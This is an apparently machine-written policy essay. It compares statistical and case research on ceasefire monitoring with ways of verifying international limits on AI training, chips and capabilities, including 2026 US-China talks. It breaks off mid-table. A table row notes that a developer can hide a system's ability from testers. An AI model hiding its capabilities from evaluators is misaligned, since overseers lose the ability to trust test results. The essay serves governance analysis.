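# Lessons from ceasefire monitoring for verifying international limits on AI development

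## Ceasefires, monitoring missions and proposed limits on AI

A ceasefire is an arrangement in which one or more parties to a conflict suspend organised violence, for a few hours or for good. Ceasefire monitoring means observing, recording and reporting whether the parties keep it. The United Nations has sent monitors between hostile armies since the late 1940s, and regional organisations, governments and local civic groups have since begun monitoring too. Together they have long experience of the narrow and difficult job of checking whether parties that distrust each other are keeping a promise to hold back.

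Some researchers and politicians want states to make a promise of that kind about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI restraint agreement would limit how states, or the companies under their jurisdiction, train AI systems, what those systems can do, or how much computing power they use. As of December 2026, no verified international limit of this sort exists, so nobody can study how one performs. Any lessons from ceasefires therefore rest on a comparison, which is better at some points than at others.

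### Three classes of ceasefire

In *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (2022), Clayton, Nygård and colleagues counted 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Their list ranges from verbal promises to detailed written agreements and includes ceasefires that one side declared alone. It leaves out wars between states, which makes it less useful here, since an AI restraint agreement would bind states.

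Researchers sort ceasefires into three classes by what accompanies the promise to stop fighting. In a cessation of hostilities, the parties make only the promise. They may set start and end dates, but they don't set up any way to check compliance. Holiday truces and short humanitarian pauses are typical examples.

A preliminary ceasefire adds compliance mechanisms. The agreement may list forbidden acts, set lines that troops must stay behind, provide for monitors and create a joint commission. The commission is a standing body of the parties, often with an outside chair, that handles disputes and alleged violations. The 2018 agreement between Yemen's government and the Houthi movement over the port city of Hodeidah had most of these features, including a UN mission. A preliminary ceasefire leaves both armies intact and the dispute that started the war unresolved.

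A definitive ceasefire also dismantles the means of fighting. Fighters assemble, hand in their weapons, and return to civilian life or join a reformed army. Political terms accompany the military ones. Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas signed a definitive ceasefire in June 2016. UN observers collected the weapons, while a wider peace accord covered land, political participation and justice.

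The class of ceasefire the parties choose depends a good deal on what they are fighting about. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) describes the political scientist Malin Åkebo's comparison of two insurgencies in the Philippines. The Moro groups wanted self-rule in part of Mindanao, so the government had reason to accept a two-sided ceasefire that regulated how the forces shared territory. The communists wanted the whole state, so both they and the government preferred short ceasefires that each side declared on its own.

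Bara and colleagues report that about 70% of ceasefires have no provisions for monitoring or verification, which puts most ceasefires in or near the first class. They also report that monitored ceasefires tend to last longer, though it is harder to tell whether monitoring is the cause.

### What monitors do in an ordinary week

Monitoring and verification overlap in practice, but they are different tasks. A patrol that hears forty explosions and writes down the time and direction of each is monitoring. Verification means judging whether a specific claim is true or a specific obligation has been met. If a party has promised to keep its howitzers in a named depot, inspectors verify this by going there and comparing the guns with the declared list. A violation is any conduct that the agreement forbids, whether or not anyone detects it. A monitor's report can count only the violations that were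 detected.

Unarmed UN observers monitored the truce in Palestine from 1948, although Bara and colleagues call the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956, after the Suez crisis, the first monitoring mission of the modern era. Regional bodies such as the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) are now as likely as the UN to oversee an agreement. In other cases, the parties monitor each other through a joint commission, with or without outsiders taking part.

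Most of the work of a large civilian mission, such as the one the OSCE ran in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, is repetitive. Patrols drive along the front line in daylight, stopping at fixed points to look and listen. They log gunfire and explosions and visit weapons depots. When a villager reports a mortar strike, a patrol photographs the crater, works out the direction of fire and talks to residents. If a soldier at a checkpoint turns a patrol back, the patrol records the refusal, because denied access is also information. Liaison officers telephone commanders on both sides to arrange local pauses so that engineers can repair a power line or a pumping station. In the evening the teams file their notes, and headquarters checks them against each other and publishes a report. The joint commission meets occasionally to argue about the worst incidents.

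Much of ceasefire monitoring consists of carrying messages between people who will not speak to each other directly. This matters as much as the counting because of how ceasefires fail.

### Private information, commitment and accidents

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when some available bargain would leave both better off. Two of his answers apply equally to keeping a ceasefire.

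The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and intentions but not the other's, and both have reasons to mislead. A commander who sees trucks moving behind the opposing line at night cannot tell a food delivery from the start of an offensive. He loses ground if he wrongly assumes a delivery, and he may restart the war if he wrongly assumes an offensive.

The commitment problem is the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side may later gain by breaking. It persists even if both sides are sincere today and know everything about each other, because a party that uses the pause to rearm may be stronger in six months and may then prefer to fight. In a simple model, a party keeps the agreement as long as *G* < *p* × *L*, where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the agreement, *p* is the chance that the other side finds out in time to respond, and *L* is the loss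 the response would inflict. Monitors can raise *p* but can do little to change *G*, and *L* depends on whether anyone acts on their reports.

Accidents, meaning any violence the leaders did not order, are a third source of breakdown. A nervous sentry may fire, a unit may not have heard about the ceasefire, or two maps may show the line in different places. Bara and colleagues note that ceasefire arrangements take time to set up, that the rules may not clearly define what is forbidden, and that splinter groups may try to wreck the deal. They also list strategic violations, in which a party deliberately seeks an advantage on the battlefield or at the negotiating table. The other side may not be able to tell these from accidents.

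A hypothetical example shows why that is dangerous and how a monitor can help. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has decided to break the ceasefire. A shooting on the line in a given week is 90% likely if the rival has decided to break it, and 30% likely, because of accidents, if it has not. After one shooting, the government should raise its estimate to 25%. A monitor then investigates. It finds evidence of orders from above in 80% of incidents when the rival has decided to break the ceasefire, and mistakenly finds such evidence in 5% of incidents when it has not. Finding such evidence raises the estimate to about 84%, and finding none lowers it to about 7%. The government might well respond with shelling at 25%, but at 7% it can wait for the commission's next meeting.

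Claudia Wiehler's study of two ceasefires in Mindanao, as summarised by Bara and colleagues, found that mistaken or disproportionate retaliation can lead to escalation. Credible information helps less when a party does not want the violence to stop. The Hodeidah mission largely failed to stop the violence, and the researcher Júlia Palik attributed its difficulties to a poorly drafted agreement, a hard environment, the mission's closeness to the mediator and the parties' doubtful commitment. Monitoring seems to be a better remedy for private information and accidents than for the commitment problem, which it eases only if detected violations have consequences.

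### What an agreement on AI might limit

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal values. People usually call both the calculations and the chips "compute". An agreement could set its limit at any of several points in this process.

| Object of the limit | What the parties would promise | A difficulty in checking it |
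|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | No run above a set number of calculations | A developer can split one run into several that each look permissible |
| Chip holdings | No more than a declared stock of advanced chips | Hidden or smuggled chips; an accurate count leaves their use unknown |
| Tested capabilities | No system beyond a set level of ability, for instance in cyberattack | Results come after training, and a developer can hide ability from the testers |
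| Temporary halt | No large training runs for a fixed period | The chips stay in place with lawful work to do, and restarting is quick |

The ceasefire classes correspond loosely to these options. A temporary halt without verification or enforcement resembles a cessation of hostilities. A compute limit, which is a cap on training runs or on chips held, is more like a preliminary ceasefire if it comes with inspectors and a joint commission. The most speculative option, an agreement to dismantle or hand over chips as part of a political settlement about who controls advanced AI and who benefits from it, would be closest to a definitive ceasefire.

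Verification proposals usually focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to monitor. Data and software are easy to copy, and skilled people carry their knowledge in their heads. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, count them, deny them to a buyer and trace them through a supply chain with very few firms in it. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) required developers to report, would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if each ran at 40% of its peak speed. That much hardware needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect. How well observers could check what the chips are computing is a separate technical question.

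The case for monitoring chips has weaknesses, some of which are already visible in US export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Controls need to cover rental because a chip's users may be in a different country from the chip. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in the same report that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were building their own supply, though he judged them "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a count that relies on today's few suppliers will miss Chinese-made chips unless China opens its factories to monitoring. Training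 methods also improve, so a fixed ceiling on calculations permits more capable systems each year.

Export controls are one state's attempt to hold another back, not an AI restraint agreement. The United States promises nothing about its own training runs in return.

### US-China talks in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments most able to make such an agreement, have so far agreed only to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They set these up during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side. They are nearly identical apart from the Trump administration's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to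 "exchange views on risks and benefits".

That wording does not restrain anyone. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The Associated Press also saw no major breakthrough, though analysts it spoke to thought the working-level contacts were worth having (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). One of those contacts was a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Reuters reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

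Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident.

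Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed on the principle that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither account describes a session of the AI dialogue or a limit on training, chips or capabilities. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

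Even on Bessent's reading, the November principle would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. For now the principle is a declaration, and the incident channel is a means of communication. Neither gives one government the right to inspect anything belonging to the other.

A government or company could also pause AI development on its own. The ceasefire equivalent is a unilateral cessation of hostilities, in which one party stops fighting for a while without an agreed monitor or a matching promise from the others. Such a pause may still be worthwhile as a signal or to allow time for safety work, but a rival that doubted it would have no agreed way to check.

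A mutual limit on AI would give the doubters something to check, but like ceasefire commanders, they would have to decide what each violation meant. Rivals should expect some violations under either kind of agreement. Suppose inspectors under a future compute limit find 3,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. The chips might belong to a university that misread the rules, a company deceiving its own government, or a state programme in its first stage. The other government's officials would have to judge which explanation was right without knowing the intent, while their own developers pressed them to resume training.

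## Which ceasefire provisions go with fewer violations

To learn which ceasefire terms work, researchers usually start by collecting agreements and recording each one's terms, such as a buffer zone or a monitoring mission. They record when each agreement failed, if it did, and compare hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement fails at a particular moment, given that it has lasted until then. If monitored ceasefires have half the hazard rate of similar unmonitored ones, then among those still in force on Monday, the monitored ones are half as likely as the unmonitored ones to collapse on Tuesday.

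The evidence that monitoring helps is stronger for wars between states than for civil wars, but it doesn't settle whether monitoring is the cause in either case. Researchers also define failure so differently that comparing their numbers requires care.

### Ceasefires between states

Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, did much of the work on wars between states. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) she asked whether the content of an agreement matters or only reflects how likely peace already was. She found that stronger agreements went with longer peace, even after controlling for other influences such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. She singled out demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeeping, and joint commissions to settle disputes. She reaches the same conclusion in her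 book *Peace Time*.

A demilitarised zone keeps the armies apart, so patrols are less likely to meet by accident and a surprise attack is harder to prepare. A guarantor promises to act against whoever breaks the agreement, which raises the expected loss from cheating. Peacekeepers and joint commissions spend most of their time trying to settle incidents before anyone retaliates.

In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on interstate ceasefires for RAND, an American policy institute, and arrived at much the same list. They found that joint commissions appeared to be the most useful way of settling disputes, and that mutual inspections, site visits and aerial surveillance "may" go with longer peace. Guarantees could help, but there are very few cases to judge by. They also favoured formal, precise agreements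 over vague or informal ones. Their review adds no new cases, and Fortna was one of the report's reviewers, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

The most complete data are on peacekeeping. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) covers all 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997. It counts each pair of states separately, so a war among several countries yields several cases. A ceasefire counts as failed if the same two states fought another full-scale war before 1998. Smaller clashes are excluded. For example, the renewed fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia in 1987 does not count because it killed only about 300 people.

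Peacekeepers were present in 34 of the 48 cases. They were unarmed monitors in 26 of these and included lightly armed troops in the other eight, so the results are mostly about monitoring. At first sight, monitoring seems to do badly, because war resumed in 18 of the 34 cases with peacekeepers (53%) but in only 3 of the 14 without (21%).

### Why monitors can look harmful

Selection could produce that gap even if monitors only helped. If the UN sends monitors where peace is most likely to collapse, monitored ceasefires will fail more often, just as districts with many police officers may have more crime. Selection can also make monitors look more effective than they are. Parties that already intend to comply lose little by accepting inspections, so an agreement with strong terms may last because of the parties' intentions rather than its terms. A raw comparison of monitored and unmonitored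 ceasefires mixes both biases with the monitors' actual effect.

Fortna dealt with this in two steps. She first examined where peacekeepers go and found that, on the whole, they went to the harder cases. They were much more likely to arrive after a war that ended in a draw, and they never arrived after the most lopsided outcomes, in which one side ceased to exist or had a new government imposed on it. New missions were also more common after wars with many participants and between evenly matched states. But the UN and others were less likely to send a new mission after a war that had threatened a state's survival.

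She then put these factors into a model of how long peace lasted, along with changes in the two states' relative strength after the ceasefire. This reversed the result, and the hazard of another war was more than 85% lower with peacekeepers than without them. The reduction was 85% for unarmed monitors and 90% for armed forces, so arming peacekeepers seems to have added little. The number of peacekeepers made no detectable difference.

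Much of the raw gap comes from the Arab-Israeli wars, which supply 19 of the 48 pairs on her list of cases. Seventeen of those 19 had peacekeepers, and 16 of the 19 ended in another war. Among the other 29 cases, war resumed in 3 of 17 with peacekeepers and 2 of 12 without, or about one in six either way. The change from no difference to a large benefit depends on the other controls. Decisive victory is probably the most important of these, because several unmonitored ceasefires followed victories so clear that the loser had little to gain from fighting again.

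Controls can correct only for differences that someone has measured. A stronger method would use an instrument, which is something that affects whether peacekeepers come but has no other connection with whether peace lasts. Fortna could not find one, since most of what attracts peacekeepers also affects the prospects for peace. Ceasefires with peacekeepers also tend to include demilitarised zones and arms control. When she added those to the model, the estimated benefit of peacekeeping stayed the same but became less certain, and in some versions it missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The cases are also not independent of each other. Five of the 21 failures happened on one day in October 1948, when Israel's truces with five Arab states collapsed. She adjusted her margins of error for this kind of clustering, but the adjustment cannot make up for having fewer independent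 cases.

Some of the coding makes peacekeeping look less effective. The UN observers in the Middle East count as present between 1967 and 1973, although they were largely inactive in those years. The UN force on the Golan Heights counts as having failed in 1982 because Israel and Syria fought in Lebanon that year, although the Golan stayed quiet.

The border between El Salvador and Honduras gives a cleaner comparison because the monitors came and went. The Organization of American States sent 33 observers after the two countries fought in 1969, then withdrew all but two within six months. Clashes broke out, the observers returned, and the border calmed down. The organisation ended the mission in December 1971 because it disliked long missions, although both governments had asked it to stay. Serious fighting broke out again in 1976, and the observers went back. Selection is a less convincing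 explanation here because the observers did not leave at either government's request. But this is only one border, and the 1976 fighting came about five years after the mission ended.

Fortna treats one form of selection as part of how peacekeeping works. A government that plans to attack has reason to refuse intrusive monitors, so agreeing to them is a sign of peaceful intent. Withdrawing consent is a warning, and when Egypt told UN troops to leave in 1967, Israel took it as a sign of impending attack. This sorting helps a government judge its rival, but it also means that pressing monitors on a reluctant state would probably not achieve the full 85%.

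### Terms that one side wants to reopen

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, agreed that monitoring and penalties can help but objected to treating the strength of the agreement as the main factor. They argued that peace also depends on whether the terms match what each side could expect to win by fighting on. If the terms do not match, one side has a reason to reopen the bargain however good the monitoring is. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently favoured the same side, so that both sides could see who would win.

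Fortna reports that Suzanne Werner, using data on wars from 1816 to 1992, found in 1999 that renewed war was more likely when third parties enforced the peace, including through peacekeeping. Werner suspected a selection effect, because outsiders may guarantee a peace only when it is precarious. She thought the main cause of renewed war was change in the two states' relative strength after the fighting stopped. Fortna also found that such changes went with renewed war, but she was unsure which caused the other, since a state that expects another war will arm for it.

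Ceasefire outcomes also vary with the kind of outside pressure. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compared closely matched ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without pressure. Diplomatic pressure went with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure went with longer peace. A plausible explanation is that diplomats can get reluctant parties to sign but then lose interest, while a state that has committed forces is harder to ignore. Charap and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders who pressure parties into an agreement have to keep up the pressure afterwards.

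Monitoring is still useful despite Werner and Yuen's objection. Monitors can help reassure a party that is content with the terms but fears a surprise attack, though they can do much less about a party that thinks it signed a bad deal.

### Civil wars and the three classes

Early research on civil wars suggested that outsiders were indispensable. Walter, in *Committing to Peace* (2002), found that combatants almost always returned to war unless a third party stepped in to "enforce or verify" the transition to peace. That phrase covers two different jobs, since an enforcer punishes violations while a verifier only establishes whether they have happened.

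*Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun, 2010) examines civil-war settlements signed between 1945 and 2005. Settlements were less likely to break down if they had provisions that reduce uncertainty, such as third-party monitoring, a duty to hand over military information, and checks on whether that information is true. These were peace settlements rather than ceasefires, so the parties had usually gone further towards ending the war.

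Fighting reveals a rival's strength much better than its plans, so the parties can still lack information when a war ends. Some theorists argue that years of fighting teach each side how strong the other is, which leaves monitors with little to add. If they were entirely right, peace should be safest immediately after a war, but Fortna notes that it is most precarious then.

Until recently, most research on ceasefires in civil wars consisted of case studies and advice for practitioners, as Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict*. Clayton and Sticher made one of the broader comparisons in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*. They sorted written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 into cessations of hostilities, preliminary ceasefires and definitive ceasefires, and used records of deaths in fighting to judge how long each one held.

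The strictest test counted a ceasefire as over after one death in fighting. By that test, almost 70% of cessations of hostilities had ended after three months, compared with 50% of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones. Sticher's doctoral thesis, *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (2021), reports models covering 190 agreements. Compared with cessations of hostilities, the risk of ending at any given time was about 52% lower for preliminary ceasefires and about 71% lower for definitive ones. The ranking stayed the same when Sticher and Clayton excluded ceasefires with a fixed end date, such as holiday truces.

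Part of the difference comes from how they defined an ending. In their main models, a ceasefire also ended when the parties replaced it with a new one, which may be a sign of progress. When they counted only endings through violence, the number fell from 147 to 73. The hazard of ending was still about 50% lower for preliminary ceasefires and 57% lower for definitive ones than for bare promises, but the gap between preliminary and definitive ceasefires was no longer statistically significant.

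It is harder to say how much of this is due to monitoring, since a preliminary ceasefire may also have separation lines, a list of forbidden acts and a joint commission. The closest evidence is from one of the thesis's extra models, in which monitoring provisions went with a hazard about 56% lower among ceasefires that were not definitive, but about 80% higher among definitive ones. Sticher suspects that the higher hazard reflects selection, because parties to a full settlement can leave monitoring to the general committee that oversees the peace, and may write it into the ceasefire only when they expect trouble.

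The presence of peacekeepers made no detectable difference in these models, but ceasefires with more peacekeeping troops tended to last longer. Fortna, by contrast, found no effect of mission size in ceasefires between states.

Parties choose which class of ceasefire to sign, so comparisons between classes are subject to selection effects. Sticher argues that leaders make ceasefires more resilient to violations once they see the benefits of a settlement and trust the opponent's good faith. A definitive ceasefire may therefore last partly because both sides had already decided to stop fighting. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) argue in *Costs and Cover* that parties are more willing to accept a ceasefire when the fighting is especially costly or when mediation gives them political cover. By contrast, a party that signs to rest or to please a mediator may not intend to keep the agreement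 for long.

### Fifty agreements and a hazard ratio

Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, compared enforcement, monitoring and joint commissions in 50 civil-war ceasefire agreements written in English and signed between 1989 and 2008. Park read each agreement and noted whether it assigned a third party to enforce the ceasefire, whether it limited outsiders to work such as monitoring and verification, and whether it set up a joint commission whose members had to agree on decisions.

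An agreement counted as failed on the first day that signatories' forces took part in violence, if someone outside the fighting or more than one party confirmed it. This is a strict test, and eight agreements failed it on the day they took effect. Of the agreements that provided for third-party enforcement, 50% were violated, compared with 90% of those that provided for a joint commission. Half of the violations in the joint-commission group came within 11 days.

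To allow for other differences, Park used a Cox model, the standard tool for this kind of data. It assumes that each feature of an agreement multiplies the hazard by a constant factor:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at time *t*, which can rise and fall freely. Each *x* is a feature of the agreement, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, or as a count where several are possible. Each *b* is a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the data. If two agreements differ only in one yes-or-no feature, the hazard for the one with the feature is exp(*b*) times the hazard for the one without it. If this hazard ratio is below 1, the feature goes with fewer failures.

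Park's coefficient for third-party enforcement was −1.51. Since exp(−1.51) = 0.22, an agreement with an enforcement clause had 22% of the hazard of a similar agreement without one. If 10% of the surviving agreements without the clause fail each week, about 35% will remain after ten weeks. With the clause, about 2.2% will fail each week and 80% will remain after ten weeks.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.82, which measures how much it might vary by chance. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient gives an approximate 95% interval of −3.12 to 0.10, or hazard ratios of 0.04 to 1.10. In the ten-week example, between 31% and 96% of agreements would survive, and the low end is slightly worse than having no clause. An error this large suggests that only a handful of the 50 agreements provided for enforcement. The article's text gives *P* < 0.01 for this result, but its table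 marks it only as *P* < 0.1. The coefficient and standard error imply about 0.07, so the table is right.

The same arithmetic applies to Park's other estimates, counting from the date of signing:

| Provision | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party enforcement | −1.51 (0.82) | 0.22 | 0.04 to 1.10 |
| Third-party enforcement, with flexibility in the model | −1.21 (0.83) | 0.30 | 0.06 to 1.52 |
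| Monitoring without enforcement | −0.22 (0.33) | 0.80 | 0.42 to 1.53 |
| Joint commission | 0.25 (0.34) | 1.28 | 0.66 to 2.50 |
| Each flexibility provision | 0.28 (0.15) | 1.32 | 0.99 to 1.78 |

Park found no significant effect for monitoring alone, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that monitoring does nothing. The interval runs from a 58% reduction in the hazard to a 53% increase, so a large benefit and some harm are both possible. Monitoring could do harm because it can provoke violations as well as restrain them. Joint commissions also had no significant effect, and their interval is even wider.

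The estimated reduction associated with enforcement falls from 78% to 70% when Park's model includes flexibility provisions, which allow the parties to change or reopen the terms. This change is small compared with the standard error, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Park's conclusion that the effect disappears is therefore too strong. The estimate also loses significance when Park drops the control variables, but it is significant in a simpler model of whether an agreement failed at all. Fifty agreements are too few to tell whether enforcement clauses work, though Park's estimates give some evidence that they do.

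### Flexibility

Park's main result concerns flexibility. Scholars of trade and international law often recommend escape clauses and scheduled renegotiation, arguing that governments will promise more, and keep their promises longer, if they can adjust when circumstances change. The argument depends on the assumptions that the parties will keep dealing with each other and that one lapse will not ruin any of them.

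Lapses may be too dangerous to tolerate in a civil war, because one side often has to disarm, and a single attack could then destroy it. Unresolved issues also give each side a reason to fight for a better position before the next round of talks. Park's example is the Syrian ceasefire of December 2016, which the government and the opposition signed a few weeks before they were due to negotiate a political settlement. Any ground that either side took in those weeks could strengthen its position in the talks.

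The numbers fit this account. Each additional flexibility provision went with a 32% higher hazard counting from the date of signing, and 46% higher from the date the agreement took effect. Agreements often take effect after they are signed, which leaves time for breaches in between. The effects multiply, so by the first estimate an agreement with all five provisions has about four times the hazard of an agreement with none (1.32⁵ ≈ 4).

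Park's count gives an agreement one point for each of five features: a clause for amending particular terms, a clause for amending the whole agreement, a plan for further talks on details, a plan for negotiations on new issues, and the *absence* of a statement that the agreement is binding. The 50 agreements scored 104 points in total: 41 for lacking a statement that they were binding, 41 for plans to keep talking, and only 22 for amendment clauses. The result therefore mostly reflects agreements that left big questions open or stopped short of a firm commitment, and it provides little evidence about orderly procedures for revising a rule.

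Here too, selection could explain the link between flexibility provisions and failure. Parties that sign half-heartedly may prefer to leave terms open, and their agreements would probably fail anyway. Agreements signed after the fighting had stopped were less likely to contain flexibility provisions and had a 62–69% lower hazard of failure. Park controls for that timing but warns against treating the link as causal.

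Charap and colleagues at RAND recommend that a future ceasefire specify conditions, such as repeated violations, that would automatically start a renegotiation. They studied the Minsk agreements, which failed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014, and concluded that one flaw was the lack of any way to adapt them. When the parties missed deadlines, they kept going through the formalities instead of revising the text. Park's result seems to count against the recommendation. A party that wanted new terms could get them by violating the old ones, which is close to what Park fears. The trigger might be safer if it reopened only the clause that had failed and left the rest in force.

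### Why the results differ

The main results on monitoring look inconsistent when placed together.

| Study | Cases | What counted as failure | Result for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | 48 ceasefires between states, 1946–1997 | Another full-scale war | Hazard 85% lower with unarmed monitors present |
| Clayton and Sticher | 190 written civil-war ceasefires, 1990–2019 | Deaths above a threshold, or a new ceasefire | Hazard about 56% lower with monitoring provisions, except in definitive ceasefires |
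| Park | 50 civil-war ceasefires, 1989–2008 | First confirmed violence by signatories | Hazard 20% lower with monitoring provisions, not significant |

The two civil-war studies may be measuring the same effect with different amounts of noise, since a 56% reduction is a hazard ratio of 0.44, just inside Park's interval of 0.42 to 1.53. Fortna's 85% reduction is a ratio of 0.15, well outside that interval. That estimate has its own margin of error, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

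Fortna and Park define failure differently, which explains much of the difference between their findings. UN observers watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir from 1949, and for more than sixteen years India and Pakistan clashed there repeatedly without going back to war. Fortna counts that as a long peace, but by Park's rule the ceasefire would have failed at the first confirmed clash. If monitors mainly stop incidents from growing, as Fortna's case histories suggest, a study that stops measuring at the first incident will miss most of their effect.

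Fortna and Park also measure different things. Fortna records whether monitors were on the ground, updating this as missions arrive and leave, while Park records what the agreement provided for and cannot tell whether anyone had deployed before the first violation. Half of the violated joint-commission agreements failed within 11 days, so many of the commissions may never have met.

The kind of war may also matter. States normally keep their armies after a ceasefire and have their own intelligence services, while a rebel group may have to disarm and often cannot easily watch the government's forces. It isn't clear whether these differences make monitoring more or less effective in civil wars. Rebels have more use for a monitor's information, but information does little to protect a group that can no longer defend itself.

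### What carries over to states limiting AI

Studies of wars between states are the most relevant to AI, because states would sign the agreement. An agreement to restrain AI would also need to survive its first incidents, so evidence on the return to war is more useful than evidence on the first shot. For both reasons, Fortna's results deserve more weight than Park's.

An important weakness in the comparison is that a violation of an AI agreement could be harder to notice than shellfire. A state knows when it is being shelled, but a monitor can add, as Fortna observes, a neutral judgement on who started it. A government might learn of a rival's secret training run only when the finished system appeared, so monitors of an AI agreement would have to find violations as well as judge them. In that respect the government would be more like a rebel group without good intelligence, and the civil-war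 evidence on monitoring is too thin or too confounded by selection to show how much detection alone helps.

Third-party enforcement is poorly suited to limits on AI development, because no outside power could compel the United States or China to stop a training run. This holds whatever the true size of the effect that Walter and Park looked for. The penalty for cheating would have to come mainly from the other signatory, which could, for instance, resume its own training.

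Joint commissions look more promising. The evidence from wars between states supports them, and they suit the ambiguous incidents that a compute limit would produce, such as a store of undeclared chips with several possible owners. Park's poor results for them come from civil wars, in which many commissions may not have had time to start work. Two governments at peace could set one up before the limit took effect.

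How far the finding on flexibility applies to AI depends on what one violation could do. If a single hidden training run could give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, the parties would be in a position like that of a rebel group that has handed in its weapons, and Park's case for rigid terms would apply. If the rival could catch up within a few months, the situation would be closer to trade, where the parties can tolerate a violation and continue. Experts disagree about which is more likely. Either way, an agreement on AI could hardly leave its technical limits unchanged for years, because training methods improve. Agreeing in advance on a formula for revising a numerical limit would leave the parties much less to dispute than promising to renegotiate the whole agreement the next year.

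Werner's finding about shifts in relative strength may be the most troubling for AI, because AI capabilities can change a good deal in months, while armies usually take years to rebuild. China would have less reason to accept a limit that preserved an American lead once its own chips improved, and the United States would have less reason to accept one that let China catch up. Either government might want to leave the agreement even if inspectors reported accurately to both throughout.

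## Who observes: neutral missions, joint teams and rival inspectors

The statistical studies mostly record whether a ceasefire had monitors, not whose monitors they were. But negotiators must decide who employs the observers, where they may go and who can send them home. These choices affect what the observers find and who believes them.

### How an observer body is made

Unarmed observers cannot force their way past a checkpoint, so they first need the parties' consent to enter the territory and, in practice, a local commander's permission at each barrier. Drawing on workshops with more than 200 practitioners, officials and researchers, Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham (2021) concluded in *Ceasefire monitoring* that monitoring works better when the parties help to design it and take responsibility for it. Without the parties' support, it is unlikely to work and might make things worse.

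A mandate usually limits monitors to observing and reporting incidents, while a separate oversight body decides whether an incident was a violation and whether to respond. Buchanan and colleagues give safety as one reason for separating these roles, since monitors and their informants are in more danger if an armed group thinks they hand out punishments.

Parties also bargain over who sits on the body and who chairs it. In a commission that works by consensus, each party can block a finding against itself. If the chair can decide alone, the parties will fight hard over who gets the job. The budget also matters, because a government that pays for most of a mission can shrink it without openly objecting to anything it reported.

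Access rights cover places, documents, interviews and equipment, as well as how much warning inspectors must give. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can start a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violation within 12 hours of giving notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). But a host can limit or end observers' access by refusing a visa, expelling an official it finds troublesome or withdrawing its consent from the whole body.

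### Four forms of ceasefire monitoring

| Form | Case | Who observes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional mission | OSCE in Ukraine, 2014–2022 | Unarmed civilians from dozens of member states | Any member state, by blocking renewal |
| Joint team | South Sudan, since 2014 | International monitors alongside officers from the warring parties | The parties, by refusing access; the government, by expelling staff |
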